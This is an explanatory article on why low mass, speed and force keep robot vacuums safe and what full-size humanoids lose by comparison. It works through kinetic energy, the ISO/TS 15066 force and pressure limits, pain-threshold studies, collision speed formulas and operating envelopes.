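# Why Low Mass, Speed and Force Keep Home Robots Safe, and What Humanoids Lose

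## What protects people from a robot: limits on its energy or limits on its behaviour

Companies sell consumer robots to untrained people for use at home. The most familiar is the robot vacuum, a disc of about 4 kg that rolls across the floor at less than walking pace. It sometimes bumps its owner's ankle, which feels like a nudge. Companies now also offer humanoids for the home. A full-size humanoid has arms and a head, is roughly as tall as an adult, and usually walks on two legs. It can also weigh as much as an adult. If one topples onto someone, a heavy, rigid machine falls on them from standing height.

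Engineers can protect people from a robot by limiting its energy or its behaviour. Limiting its energy means building it too light, slow and weak to do much damage whatever happens. Limiting its behaviour means deciding in advance where it will work and what it will do there, then making sure it stays within those bounds. Home robots seem to have a good safety record, and one explanation is that this is due almost entirely to their low energy. On this view, the limits on their behaviour are loose, but this matters little because the robots are too weak to hurt anyone badly. If so, equally loose limits would not be tolerable for a full-size humanoid, which lacks that protection.

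### Mass, speed, energy, force and pressure

Mass is the amount of matter in a body, and a litre bottle of water has a mass of 1 kg. Speed is distance over time; a person out walking covers about 1.4 metres each second. Kinetic energy, the energy of a moving body, is half its mass times its speed squared:

E = ½ m v²

Kinetic energy is measured in joules (J). The water bottle lands with about 1 J after a 10 cm drop. Doubling a robot's mass doubles its kinetic energy, but doubling its speed quadruples it, because the formula squares the speed.

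Force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons (N), and holding up the bottle takes about 10 N. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. If the bottle's 10 N rests on one square centimetre of fingertip, the pressure is 10 N/cm². On an edge with a tenth of that area, the pressure is ten times higher, so a sharp-cornered robot can do harm at an energy that would do little harm from a padded one.

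*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compares the energy of a robot working in a factory with limits for blunt contact in which the person can move away. The limits are 0.49 J for the hand and 1.6 J for the chest, equal to the energy of a 1 kg water bottle after falling 5 cm and 16 cm. These limits are cautious, far below the energy that breaks a bone, and the factory robot peaked at 0.295 J.

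A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has 0.18 J of kinetic energy, which is below even the limit for the hand. A 68 kg humanoid walking at 1 m/s has 34 J, nearly 190 times as much. Both figures are calculated from round numbers, and not all of the 34 J would enter a person, since only part of the robot's mass acts at the point of contact. The difference is large enough that even considerable error in these estimates would not eliminate it.

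Kinetic energy at walking speed is also only part of the hazard. A better measure is deliverable energy, which is all the energy a robot could put into a person from its motion, from its height if it falls, and from its motors if they keep pushing. A motor that presses with 100 N over a distance of 10 cm does 10 J of work, even if it moves so slowly that its kinetic energy is close to zero. If the 68 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 530 J.

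Even a robot vacuum can do harm in some positions. A 4 kg vacuum at the top of a 2.5 m high staircase would lose almost 100 J of potential energy if it fell to the bottom, and only a sensor that detects the drop keeps it on the landing.

A robot's motors also hold some of its energy. Many robots use small motors that drive the joints through gears. At a gear ratio of 100 to 1, the motor spins 100 times as fast as the joint, and since rotational energy grows with the square of speed, the motor's inertia is multiplied by 10,000 at the joint. A slim arm can therefore strike like a much heavier one. Eric Jang, who then led AI work at the humanoid maker 1X, gave this in *Motor Physics* (2024) as the reason most humanoid companies start in factories rather than homes. 1X promotes its robots partly on their low gearing, so Jang had a commercial interest in the argument, but the arithmetic is correct.

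### The operating envelope

A robot's operating envelope is the set of places, people, objects and tasks for which its makers have specified and tested its behaviour. The idea comes mostly from self-driving cars, where engineers call it the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, adopts the car industry's definition of the term as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) applies the term to AI-based systems in general.

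The University of York's guidance on autonomous vehicles asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. A robot vacuum meets these requirements only weakly. Its maker plans for flat indoor floors and furniture that stays put during a cleaning run. When the robot meets a loose cable or a spilled bowl of water, it may not detect the change, and its usual safe state is to stop and wait for its owner.

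For cars, BSI (2023) uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a system actually meets in use, which may lie outside those it was designed for. Such a mismatch is likely in homes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that turn camera images and spoken or written requests into movement, lists things found in homes but mostly not on factory floors: furniture that moves, pets, children, sharp tools, hot surfaces and cleaning chemicals.

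The more a robot can do, the harder it is to define its safety envelope. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. Even if the robot has handled lamps and glassware many times and its arm touches nothing else on the way, the cord drags the pitcher off the table. An engineer could add a rule about cords, but the next home will contain some other combination of objects that the rules don't cover.

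### Why machine safety puts physical limits first

The current edition of ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on machine safety (ISO, 2010), sets a fixed order for safety measures. Designers must start with inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces its risk through the properties of the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. Where that falls short, they add safeguards. Some safeguards are barriers such as fences, which are little use in a living room. The rest are protective functions, which depend on sensors, programs or switches working when needed. Warnings and instructions come last.

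ISO (2003) justified this order on the grounds that measures built into the machine are likely to stay effective, while even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may ignore the manual. The draft revision, ISO (2025), repeats this reasoning nearly word for word. The inherent measures it lists include low actuating force and limits on the mass or speed of moving parts, which limit their kinetic energy.

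The same draft moves the rules for control systems from the chapter on inherently safe design, where the 2010 edition has them, to the chapter on safeguards. That would make it harder for a maker to call a software cap on a robot's speed inherently safe design, as the old layout perhaps allowed. The revision is not final. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), a listing by the German standards body, shows a further draft that was open for comment until September 2026.

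If a vacuum's motors cannot push it past 0.3 m/s even at full battery voltage, its kinetic energy cannot exceed 0.18 J, whether the cause is a mapping error, a faulty update or an intruder in the owner's account. Suppose instead that a humanoid's arm can swing at 4 m/s but its software holds it to 0.5 m/s. The arm is gentle while the software works, but if the software fails, its speed can rise eightfold and its kinetic energy 64-fold. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardware limits how much safety software can provide, and that soft, mechanically safe designs reduce the consequences of control failures, which it regards as inevitable.

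The off switch, the most trusted protective function, may not make a two-legged robot safe. An arm bolted to the floor normally becomes safe when someone cuts its power. A full-size humanoid is usually dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only while its motors are actively balancing it, so cutting the power can make it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* makes this argument for a robot weighing 150 pounds, the 68 kg used in the calculation above. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks responds to a reader's suggestion that a falling robot could switch off its motors to avoid flailing. He replies that by then the limbs already carry the energy and will hit whatever is in their way, with or without power.

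So balance becomes a protective function, and standards bodies are still working out what to require of it. In its report on humanoids, the engineers' association IEEE (2025) concluded that most existing robot standards are written for machines that stay upright without active balancing. ISO has a committee draft for robots that balance actively, but it covers only industrial sites. For the home, a revised ISO standard on service robots was in its approval phase, and BSI issued a draft standard for household robots for comment in January 2026.

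Limiting a robot's energy limits the harm it can do with its own body, but not the harm from what it carries or sets in motion. Tsai and colleagues worry about a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog, and Sinha and colleagues about one that mixes bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen. Robot vacuums avoid this problem because they have no hands, but even a very weak arm could do either.

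### The argument: four premises and a conclusion

With these terms in place, the explanation and the warning that people draw from it look like this:

1. Consumer robots such as vacuums often leave the conditions for which their makers designed them.
2. Serious injuries are nevertheless rare.
3. Low deliverable energy explains this better than well-drawn operating envelopes do.
4. Full-size humanoids have far more deliverable energy.

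The conclusion is that an operating envelope that was good enough for a robot vacuum is not good enough for a full-size humanoid.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that home robots have a good safety record because of their low energy, not because of carefully designed limits on their behaviour. There is a reasonable case for the opposite. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) attributes the reliability of robot vacuums to their fixed task, which is close to a well-designed limit on behaviour. If such limits protect people, vacuums should have few mishaps of any kind, whereas if low energy does, they should have regular mishaps but hurt almost nobody.

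General-purpose robots still fail often in unfamiliar homes. According to the same paper, the humanoid maker Figure AI reports that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before, in a test the company ran itself. Any attempt in which someone had to step in for safety counted as a failure, but the figure does not separate dangerous failures from harmless ones.

The least disputable part of the argument is that full-size humanoids have more energy than smaller ones. Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, points out that people feel safe beside half-size humanoids and expect larger ones to be much the same. But if every length doubles, volume and mass increase eightfold, and Brooks reckons that the energy the motors must supply to keep the robot upright does too. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the centre of mass also drops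 twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. He now builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, so his reasoning needs checking, but it is sound on this point.

ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If a million homes each have a vacuum that bumps someone 50 times a year, and one bump in ten million causes a serious injury, there will be five serious injuries a year. Now suppose humanoids replace the vacuums, and one unplanned contact in a hundred causes a serious injury. To keep the total at five, each humanoid could have such a contact only once in 2,000 years. These numbers are invented, but in general, if each contact becomes 100,000 times more likely to injure, contacts must become 100,000 times rarer to keep the number of injuries the same. An envelope that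 lets a robot bump into someone every week is far too permissive. People might accept more injuries from a machine that does far more for them, as they do with cars, which would relax the requirement somewhat, but hardly by a factor of thousands.

There are also rival explanations for the rarity of serious injuries:

- Contact happens only at foot level. A vacuum touches shoes and ankles, and almost never a face or a throat.
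- The motion is predictable. People learn within days how a vacuum moves, and step over it.
- Injuries go unreported. Owners may not tell the maker or a regulator about a fall over a robot, and a hospital may record it as an ordinary fall.

A full-size humanoid would lose the protection of low energy, and also that of foot-level contact and predictable motion, because it reaches head height and moves in ways that are harder to anticipate. A light, soft humanoid would keep most of the protection if low energy has kept people safe around robot vacuums, but much less if people have been safe because vacuums stay on the floor and move predictably.

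Under-reporting would mean that the safety record is not as good as it looks, and that nobody knows how safe the loose limits were. ISO's 2025 draft cautions designers not to presume that a risk is low because a machine has few or no accidents on record.

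## Collaborative factory arms: force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are factory arms that work beside people without a fence. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016, limits how hard they may touch a worker. The limits vary by body part. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* applied one of them, the 1.6 J chest limit, to its factory robot. ISO wrote the limits for workplaces, but they are still the most detailed ones available for judging a home robot.

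### How the specification allows contact

The specification describes four ways for a person and a robot to share a workspace. The worker can steer the arm by hand, the arm can stop when someone comes in, or it can slow down and stop as someone gets closer. The fourth, power and force limiting, allows a moving arm to touch people as long as every contact stays under set limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that only this method accounts for physical contact.

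The limits depend on the type of contact. A transient contact is a blow that lasts less than half a second under the specification, after which the struck body part can move away. In a quasi-static contact, the body part is trapped, for example between the arm and a table. Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots compares transient contact to a bump and quasi-static contact to a squeeze in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. The force limit for the chest is 140 N in a squeeze, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, and 280 N in a bump.

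DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers, expects installers to measure these contacts. In the method from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the installer drives the arm into a fixed device with a spring about as stiff as the relevant body part, a force sensor and a pressure-sensitive film. The installation fails the test if either force or pressure exceeds its limit. Slowing the arm down usually fixes excess force, but excess pressure may require a rounder or softer tool.

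During the test, installers must either switch off any software cap that does not count as a safety function or assume the worst case. Most cobots need protective functions because their motors could push harder or move faster than the limits allow. DGUV expects these cobots to monitor torque or force, speed and position, and it describes only miniature robots as inherently safe. A cobot therefore stays within the limits partly because its arm is light and partly because of certified software, in a workspace laid out in advance.

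### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, described in DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. In each test, a plunger with a rounded square tip, 14 mm on each side, pressed on one of 29 points on the volunteer's body. The force rose by 2 to 5 N each second until the volunteer pushed a button to signal that the pressure had begun to hurt. About 100 healthy adults took part, giving roughly 9,000 usable measurements.

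DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds. Three quarters of the thresholds lie below that limit, so most volunteers had already felt some pain before the pressure reached it. The pain was slight because each test stopped as soon as the volunteer reported it.

DGUV's research institute derived the force limits differently, from a review of 180 published sources. They mark the threshold for injuries below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where level 1 means a minor injury. By DGUV's own account, only the pressure limits are strictly pain-onset limits, though people often describe the whole table that way.

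For a short blow, the specification doubles both the force and pressure limits, except on the head. DGUV took the factor from two papers, from 1997 and 2003. Multipliers in the literature were at least two and usually more, so DGUV considered doubling cautious.

A robot has to meet both limits because the pressure limit is tighter for small contacts and the force limit for large ones. In a squeeze, the pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 N/cm². On a contact patch of 0.8 cm², this allows 96 N, which is below the chest's force limit of 140 N. Above about 1.2 cm², the force limit is tighter, so a larger patch no longer permits a harder push. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area lets the robot move twice as fast, but this only holds while the pressure limit is tighter.

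### What later volunteers felt

The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, ran a series of studies between 2015 and 2019 to test limits that had come from the literature. Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe the methods in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. The team used the same type of device as the Mainz researchers for squeezes, and a weighted pendulum with a foam pad 30 mm across for blows. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they could not tense up before the impact. The team raised the pendulum's speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop". Physicians ruled out any test on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

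*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later journal article on the same work, reports about 29,000 observations from 112 volunteers at 28 body locations. None of the volunteers was hurt.

The table compares the specification's force limits with those that Behrens and Pliske proposed for blows.

| Body region | Specification, squeeze (N) | Specification, blow (N) | Fraunhofer IFF, blow (N) |
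| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forehead | 130 | not doubled | 130 |
| Face | 65 | not doubled | 70 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 110–120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 80 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 150 |
| Lower arm | 160 | 320 | 150–190 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 250–480 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 270–280 |

The specification looks too permissive for the trunk and too strict for much of the hand. Doubling the limit for a squeeze to get the limit for a blow turned out to be a poor rule, because the measured ratio between the two pain thresholds ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint. On the chest, the highest threshold recorded for any volunteer was about 240 N, so everyone tested there felt pain below the 280 N the specification allows. A contact area broader than the 30 mm pad might have let them bear more force, but probably not enough to close a gap of more than two to one.

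The two groups also disagreed about pressure. When Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz test with a control group of about ten people, pain began at roughly the same forces but at much lower pressures. The limit for the jaw muscle was 30 N/cm² instead of 110 N/cm². A control group this small is weak evidence by itself, but a 2019 South Korean study also found pressures close to the Fraunhofer ones. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz values do not represent people's actual pain thresholds and recommended replacing them.

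### Pain and injury

A robot can exceed a pain-onset limit without injuring anyone. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* puts the onset of blunt injury, meaning a bruise or swelling, at about three times the force at which pain begins. It therefore calls for a debate about whether pain is too strict a limit, since it makes cobots work slowly.

If the same ratio held for the chest, bruising would begin at around 330 to 360 N, not far above the specification's 280 N limit. That would fit DGUV's description of the force limits as thresholds for slight injury.

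The evidence for the ratio is thin, however. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) presents a pilot study of injury with groups of 14, 4 and 3 volunteers, all struck on the arm or the back of the hand. MRI scans picked up injuries that skin inspection missed. One line of the slides puts the pain thresholds above the injury thresholds, the reverse of what the journal article reports. This may be a mistake, but the factor of three is best treated as provisional. Fracturing a skull takes far more force than causing these injuries, which is relevant to the Figure 02 lawsuit.

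The pilot study also shows how much shape affects pain. In one test, a 16.5 kg pendulum moving at 1 m/s produced a peak force of 928 N and a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. In another, at almost the same mass and speed but with a smaller contact area, the peak force was 292 N, the peak pressure was 366 N/cm², and the pain rating was 4.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

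The specification converts force limits into speed limits for the robot by modeling a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, mR, is that of the part of the robot involved in the collision, and the other, mH, is that of the part of the body involved. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the flesh. Zanella and colleagues give the full derivation.

The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is

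v* = v × mR / (mR + mH)

Before contact the kinetic energy is ½ mR v². At the moment of greatest compression it is ½ (mR + mH) v*². The difference between the two has gone into the flesh:

transferred energy = ½ × [mR mH / (mR + mH)] × v²

The term in square brackets is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. The next step is to find how much energy the flesh can take. A spring that pushes back with force F is compressed by F/k and stores ½ k (F/k)², so at the force limit

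tissue limit = F² / 2k

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = (F / √k) × √(1/mR + 1/mH)

The limit applies at the moment of greatest compression, so it doesn't matter whether the robot bounces off afterwards. Zanella and colleagues stress this because the specification derives the same formula by assuming a collision with no bounce, which is rare in real collisions.

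The model leaves out any push from the motors during the blow. It also treats flesh as a spring of constant stiffness, though flesh is soft at first and then stiffens. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, measured the stiffer part of that response in the Fraunhofer volunteers. They found 25.6 N/mm at the breastbone, close to the specification's 25 N/mm for the chest. They found 1.7 N/mm at the abdomen, where the specification gives 10, and 233 N/mm at the forehead, where it gives 150. A stiffer forehead means a lower safe speed than the specification's figure implies.

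### Effective mass

The formula uses effective masses, meaning the mass each side presents at the point and in the direction of contact. For a person, this depends on what the struck part is attached to and whether it can move away. A typical man's forearm has a mass of about 1.4 kg, but the specification sets its effective mass at 2 kg because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. A thigh has a mass of about 9.8 kg, but its effective mass is set at 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away from a blow.

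The specification calculates a robot's effective mass as its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. By this rule the Franka Emika Panda, a slim research arm, has an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. The true value changes with the arm's pose and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues report that the rule is often too cautious, but that in some poses the effective mass is higher than the rule assumes, so the calculated speed limit is too high. High gearing, which Jang blames for slim arms that strike like heavy ones, also raises the effective mass.

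### The chest example

For a blow to the chest, the force limit is 280 N, the stiffness 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and the effective mass of the body 40 kg. DGUV's table gives the same force and stiffness as the one reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), which also supplies the 40 kg. The tissue limit is

280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.57 J

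or about 1.6 J. Suppose that the robot's effective mass is 4 kg, like a light cobot's. The reduced mass is then 4 × 40 / 44 = 3.6 kg, and the highest speed at which it may strike is 0.93 m/s. With an effective mass of 60 kg, roughly a full-size humanoid with its whole body behind the blow, the reduced mass is 24 kg and the speed limit falls to 0.36 m/s.

The 60 kg robot has 15 times the mass of the lighter one but must move only 2.6 times slower, because a person who is free to move gets pushed along instead of absorbing all the energy. At 0.36 m/s the 60 kg robot has 3.9 J of kinetic energy. Only 1.6 J goes into the chest, and the other 2.3 J stays in the motion of the robot and person, who move off together at 0.22 m/s. Under this formula, even an extremely heavy machine could touch the chest at up to 0.28 m/s.

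A 68 kg humanoid walking at 1 m/s carries 34 J of kinetic energy. If it walked into someone, an estimated 12.6 J would enter the person's chest if the robot's whole mass counts, or 9.2 J under the specification's halving rule, which ISO wrote for arms. Those are six to eight times the energy limit. The peak force in the model is 680 to 790 N, compared with a limit of 280 N and a measured pain threshold of around 110 N. The collision would therefore hurt, and would probably bruise, unless the robot was padded or had nearly stopped before contact.

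The limits vary considerably with the assumptions. The next table gives the permitted speed for blunt contact with the chest in three cases, all calculated with a stiffness of 25 N/mm.

| Case | Force limit (N) | 4 kg effective mass | 60 kg effective mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person free to move, specification's limit | 280 | 0.93 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Person free to move, Fraunhofer IFF's limit | 110 | 0.36 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
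| Person pinned against a wall, specification's limit | 140 | 0.44 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

### When a body part cannot move away

The last row of the table treats a pinned person as a body of infinite mass. The person can't recoil, so all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the flesh and the formula becomes v = F / √(k mR). The permitted speed then keeps falling as the robot gets heavier, instead of levelling off at 0.28 m/s as it does in open space, so a heavy robot has to slow down far more when the person is against a wall.

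Zanella and colleagues show that the specification lowers the force limit for a squeeze but keeps the same two-mass model, as if the trapped body part could still recoil. The error is worst for light body parts. The specification's method would let a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg close on a hand at 0.71 m/s, but if the hand is flat against a table, the safe speed is 0.26 m/s. At 0.71 m/s the force would reach almost 390 N, above even the 280 N peak that DGUV tolerates at the start of a clamping contact.

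In practice, other rules cover much of this problem. DGUV fixes its measuring device in place, so the device cannot recoil either, and a test with it would measure the 390 N. Behrens and Elkmann also read the specification as forbidding fast clamping altogether. The formula is a design aid, and a designer who relied on it alone would get the wrong answer for trapped hands.

DGUV wants installers to prevent clamping or confine it to the hands and arms, and requires a way for a trapped worker to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes. This works for an arm on a fixed base, but releasing the joints of a robot that balances on two legs could bring more of its weight down on the trapped person, who would need another way out.

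### Heads and sharp tools

The head has the lowest force limits, and they are not doubled for transient contact. The forehead's limit of 130 N on a 150 N/mm spring corresponds to 0.06 J, about 1/28 of the chest's limit. The specification's main rule is that the arm should not contact the head at all, so these limits are only a fallback. DGUV tells installers to keep the arm's path away from heads, even under foreseeable misuse. If they cannot fully do so, they must minimize and measure head contacts, and the arm must never touch the eyes or larynx.

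An installer can do this by limiting how high the arm reaches. That doesn't work in a living room, where people sit on sofas, lie on the floor and bend down to pick things up. If a robot can't detect which body part it might hit, its speed has to be set for the worst case, which is the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate the limits for the Panda arm. It may strike a chest at about 1.5 m/s on average across its poses, but a face at only 0.22 m/s. Using the specification's rule for the arm's mass, and allowing for the chance that the head is trapped, lowers the face limit to 0.10 m/s, at which moving a cup one metre takes ten seconds.

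The limits don't apply to sharp contacts, which the specification rules out. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* classifies a shape as sharp if its effective contact area is 0.5 cm². Nelson Shea raises the question of a weak robot that handles a knife. Suppose the blade touches skin along 10 mm of an edge 0.05 mm wide. A push of 10 N then produces 2,000 N/cm², while the highest pressure limit for any body part in a squeeze is 300 N/cm². The robot's low force doesn't make this safe, so a cobot's installer has to address the hazard through the choice of tool.

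### Children and frail people

These numbers come from healthy volunteers, mostly of working age. The Fraunhofer team accepted people aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone with a medical condition that might cause complications. Thresholds still differed between men and women at some body locations, and the article's proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male. The article has no data on children, people in their eighties or anyone with brittle bones.

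The ISO/TS 15066 formula can't be adapted to children by changing body mass alone, because it then allows faster impacts against a more vulnerable person. Suppose that a child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kg instead of 40 kg, and the force limit and stiffness stay the same for lack of better values. The permitted speed for the 60 kg robot rises from 0.36 m/s to 0.60 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily and absorbs less energy. The child would be moving at about 0.5 m/s after the impact. A correct version would need a child's own force limit and tissue stiffness, and researchers can't ethically get these by hitting children with a pendulum until they ask to stop.

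A small child's head is at about the height of an adult's hip, so a robot arm that would only touch an adult's trunk could hit a child in the face.

A push well within every limit can still make someone in their eighties fall and break a hip. DGUV says that a cobot must not knock a worker over, but the speed formula does not account for balance. For frail people, the fall may matter more than the contact itself, and researchers in Mainz and Magdeburg did not measure the risk of falling.

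### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of Part 2 includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged, as an annex. The latest revision was meant to put verified limits into Part 2, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. If the values are unchanged, the revision did not add verified force limits, even though the Fraunhofer team finished its tests in 2019.

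The new edition also drops the idea of a collaborative robot. Only an application, meaning the robot with its tool, task and surroundings, can now count as collaborative. Zanella and colleagues explain that people had come to believe cobots were safe by design, and so took too little care installing them. Nelson Shea's knife illustrates the problem, since the same arm could be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade.

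This is awkward for a general-purpose home robot. An installer can assess an arm that moves one part along one path, but a household humanoid picks up a different object every few minutes, and each object changes the contact area, the mass and the places where a hand could get caught. The humanoid has no single application to assess, and its owner is not going to measure contact forces before each task.

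The scope of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products for household use and service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes hazards that arise when people of all ages or adults who are not at work have access, and hazards from the movement of a robot on a mobile platform. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2011 edition already excluded non-industrial robots and that the new one lists the exclusions in more detail. Personal care robots and robots that balance have their own standards, finished or in preparation.

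### A draft for machines in general

A separate ISO draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), numbered ISO/TR 21260, would give contact limits for moving machinery of any kind. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than requirements. Its introduction names consumers among those it could affect, where a machine is for their use, so it is more relevant to home robots than ISO 10218 is.

The draft drops the body map and applies one set of limits to everything up to the shoulders. These limits depend on how often a contact happens. Blows that could occur at any frequency are limited to 44 N and 56 N/cm². Blows that the same person would suffer no more than once a day are limited to 120 N and 150 N/cm², with some risk of minor bruising. The corresponding force limits for squeezes are 22 N and 43 N.

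These limits appear much stricter than the 2016 ones. The chest limit is 280 N in ISO/TS 15066 and 120 N in the draft, which is close to what the Fraunhofer volunteers tolerated. The comparison is inexact because each force limit in the draft is roughly its pressure limit multiplied by 0.8 cm², the smallest contact area the draft considers. It is therefore unclear whether a broad, padded surface would have to meet the same force limit.

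Counting contacts makes sense for a home, where a robot stays with the same few people for years and a bump that nobody minds once would bother them twenty times a day. Otherwise, the draft has the same gaps as the factory limits. It covers only adults and excludes sharp surfaces, contact above the shoulders and injuries from a fall after the first contact. The vote on the final draft closed in September 2025. The Serbian standards institute's listing of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) shows that the draft went back to its committee in October, and ISO still lists it as "not published".

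## Robot vacuums: weak machines with loose limits on behaviour

Owners take a robot vacuum out of the box and let it drive among feet, toys and pets. Unlike with a cobot, no engineer first measures how hard it hits them. Comparing the vacuum with the contact limits for cobots shows how much margin its low mass and speed provide.

### Mass, speed and push

The Roborock Saros Z70, an expensive model with a small arm on top, weighs 10.8 pounds (4.9 kg), according to Homes & Gardens. Many simpler models are lighter, so 4 kg is a fair round figure. Makers seldom advertise speed or pushing force, so the speed of 0.3 m/s is an assumption, and 0.5 m/s is worth checking too.

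Wheel slip limits how hard a robot vacuum can push, however strong its motors are, which makes it a good example of inherently safe design. Rubber wheels on a dry floor start to slip when the push reaches roughly the weight of the robot. A 4 kg vacuum that keeps driving against someone can therefore press with about 40 N at most, and with less on dusty tiles. For the 4.9 kg Z70, the maximum is 48 N. Both figures are below 65 N, the limit for the face and the lowest force limit in ISO/TS 15066.

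### A bump on the shin and a bump on the face

A moving vacuum hits harder than it pushes. Rearranging the specification's two-mass model gives the peak force of a blow:

F = v × √(k × reduced mass)

For the lower leg, the specification uses a stiffness of 60 N/mm and an effective mass of 75 kg. The reduced mass is then 3.8 kg, and a 4 kg vacuum at 0.3 m/s hits the shin with

0.3 × √(60,000 × 3.8) = 143 N

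The limit for a blow to the lower leg is 260 N. At 0.5 m/s the force would be 239 N, which is under the limit, but the Z70 would reach 263 N, slightly over it. The model overstates these forces because it treats the vacuum as a rigid block that hits squarely, while a real one often glances off and turns.

The vacuum can exceed the force limit if it hits the face of someone asleep on a mattress on the floor, or of a baby on a play mat. Using the specification's values of 75 N/mm for the stiffness of the face and 4.4 kg for the effective mass of the head, the same vacuum at the same speed produces 119 N, well above the 65 N limit. If the head rests against a wall and can't recoil, the force is 164 N. The vacuum would have to slow to 0.16 m/s to stay within the limit for a free head, and to 0.12 m/s for a trapped one.

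A blow of 119 N to the face would hurt but probably wouldn't injure an adult. If bruising begins at about three times the force at which pain begins, it takes around 200 N to bruise the face. That figure doesn't apply to eyes or babies. Apart from those cases, the vacuum's low energy protects people from serious injury but not always from pain.

### What a soft bumper changes

Most vacuums have a sprung bumper across the front. It works as a switch, so that pressing it makes the robot stop and reverse. It also acts as a second spring between the robot and the person, and the two springs in series are softer than either alone:

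1/k = 1/k(bumper) + 1/k(flesh)

If the bumper has a stiffness of 5 N/mm and the face 75 N/mm, their combined stiffness is 4.7 N/mm, a sixteenth of the face's alone. Impact force is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so it falls to a quarter, from 119 N to 30 N.

This only works if the bumper has room to compress by 6 mm, the distance at which it reaches 30 N. If it hits its stop after 5 mm, the flesh absorbs the remaining energy with no more cushioning from the bumper. The table gives the peak force for a 4 kg vacuum at 0.3 m/s, using assumed values for the bumper's stiffness and travel rather than those of a particular model.

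| Contact | Limit (N) | No bumper (N) | Bumper with 5 mm of travel (N) | Bumper with 10 mm of travel (N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shin, standing adult | 260 | 143 | 114 | 40 |
| Face, head free to move | 65 | 119 | 69 | 30 |
| Face, head against a wall | 65 | 164 | 133 | 41 |

The bumper's switch softens a collision less than its spring does. Even if the wheels braked at the instant of contact and gripped perfectly, the vacuum would need nearly 5 mm to stop from 0.3 m/s. With a short bumper, most of the blow is over before braking can slow the vacuum much. A maker could bring the vacuum within the face limit by adding a few millimetres of soft travel to the bumper, without reducing the machine's weight or improving its software.

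### How often vacuums leave their operating envelope

Robot vacuums often end up outside the conditions their makers designed them for. Sarveshwar Arunprasad, who leads the verification of robot systems at Dyson, said in Ideal Home's *Why does my robot vacuum cleaner keep getting stuck?* that they "rely on a clear environment". The usual causes of stoppages are loose cables, dim rooms and clutter. Robot vacuums also suck in socks and light rugs, according to Engadget's *What are the downsides of robot vacuums?* If the owner moves the furniture, the vacuum can lose its landmarks, and BGR's *10 Common Mistakes Robot Vacuum Owners Should Try To Avoid* warns that it may then leave through an open front door.

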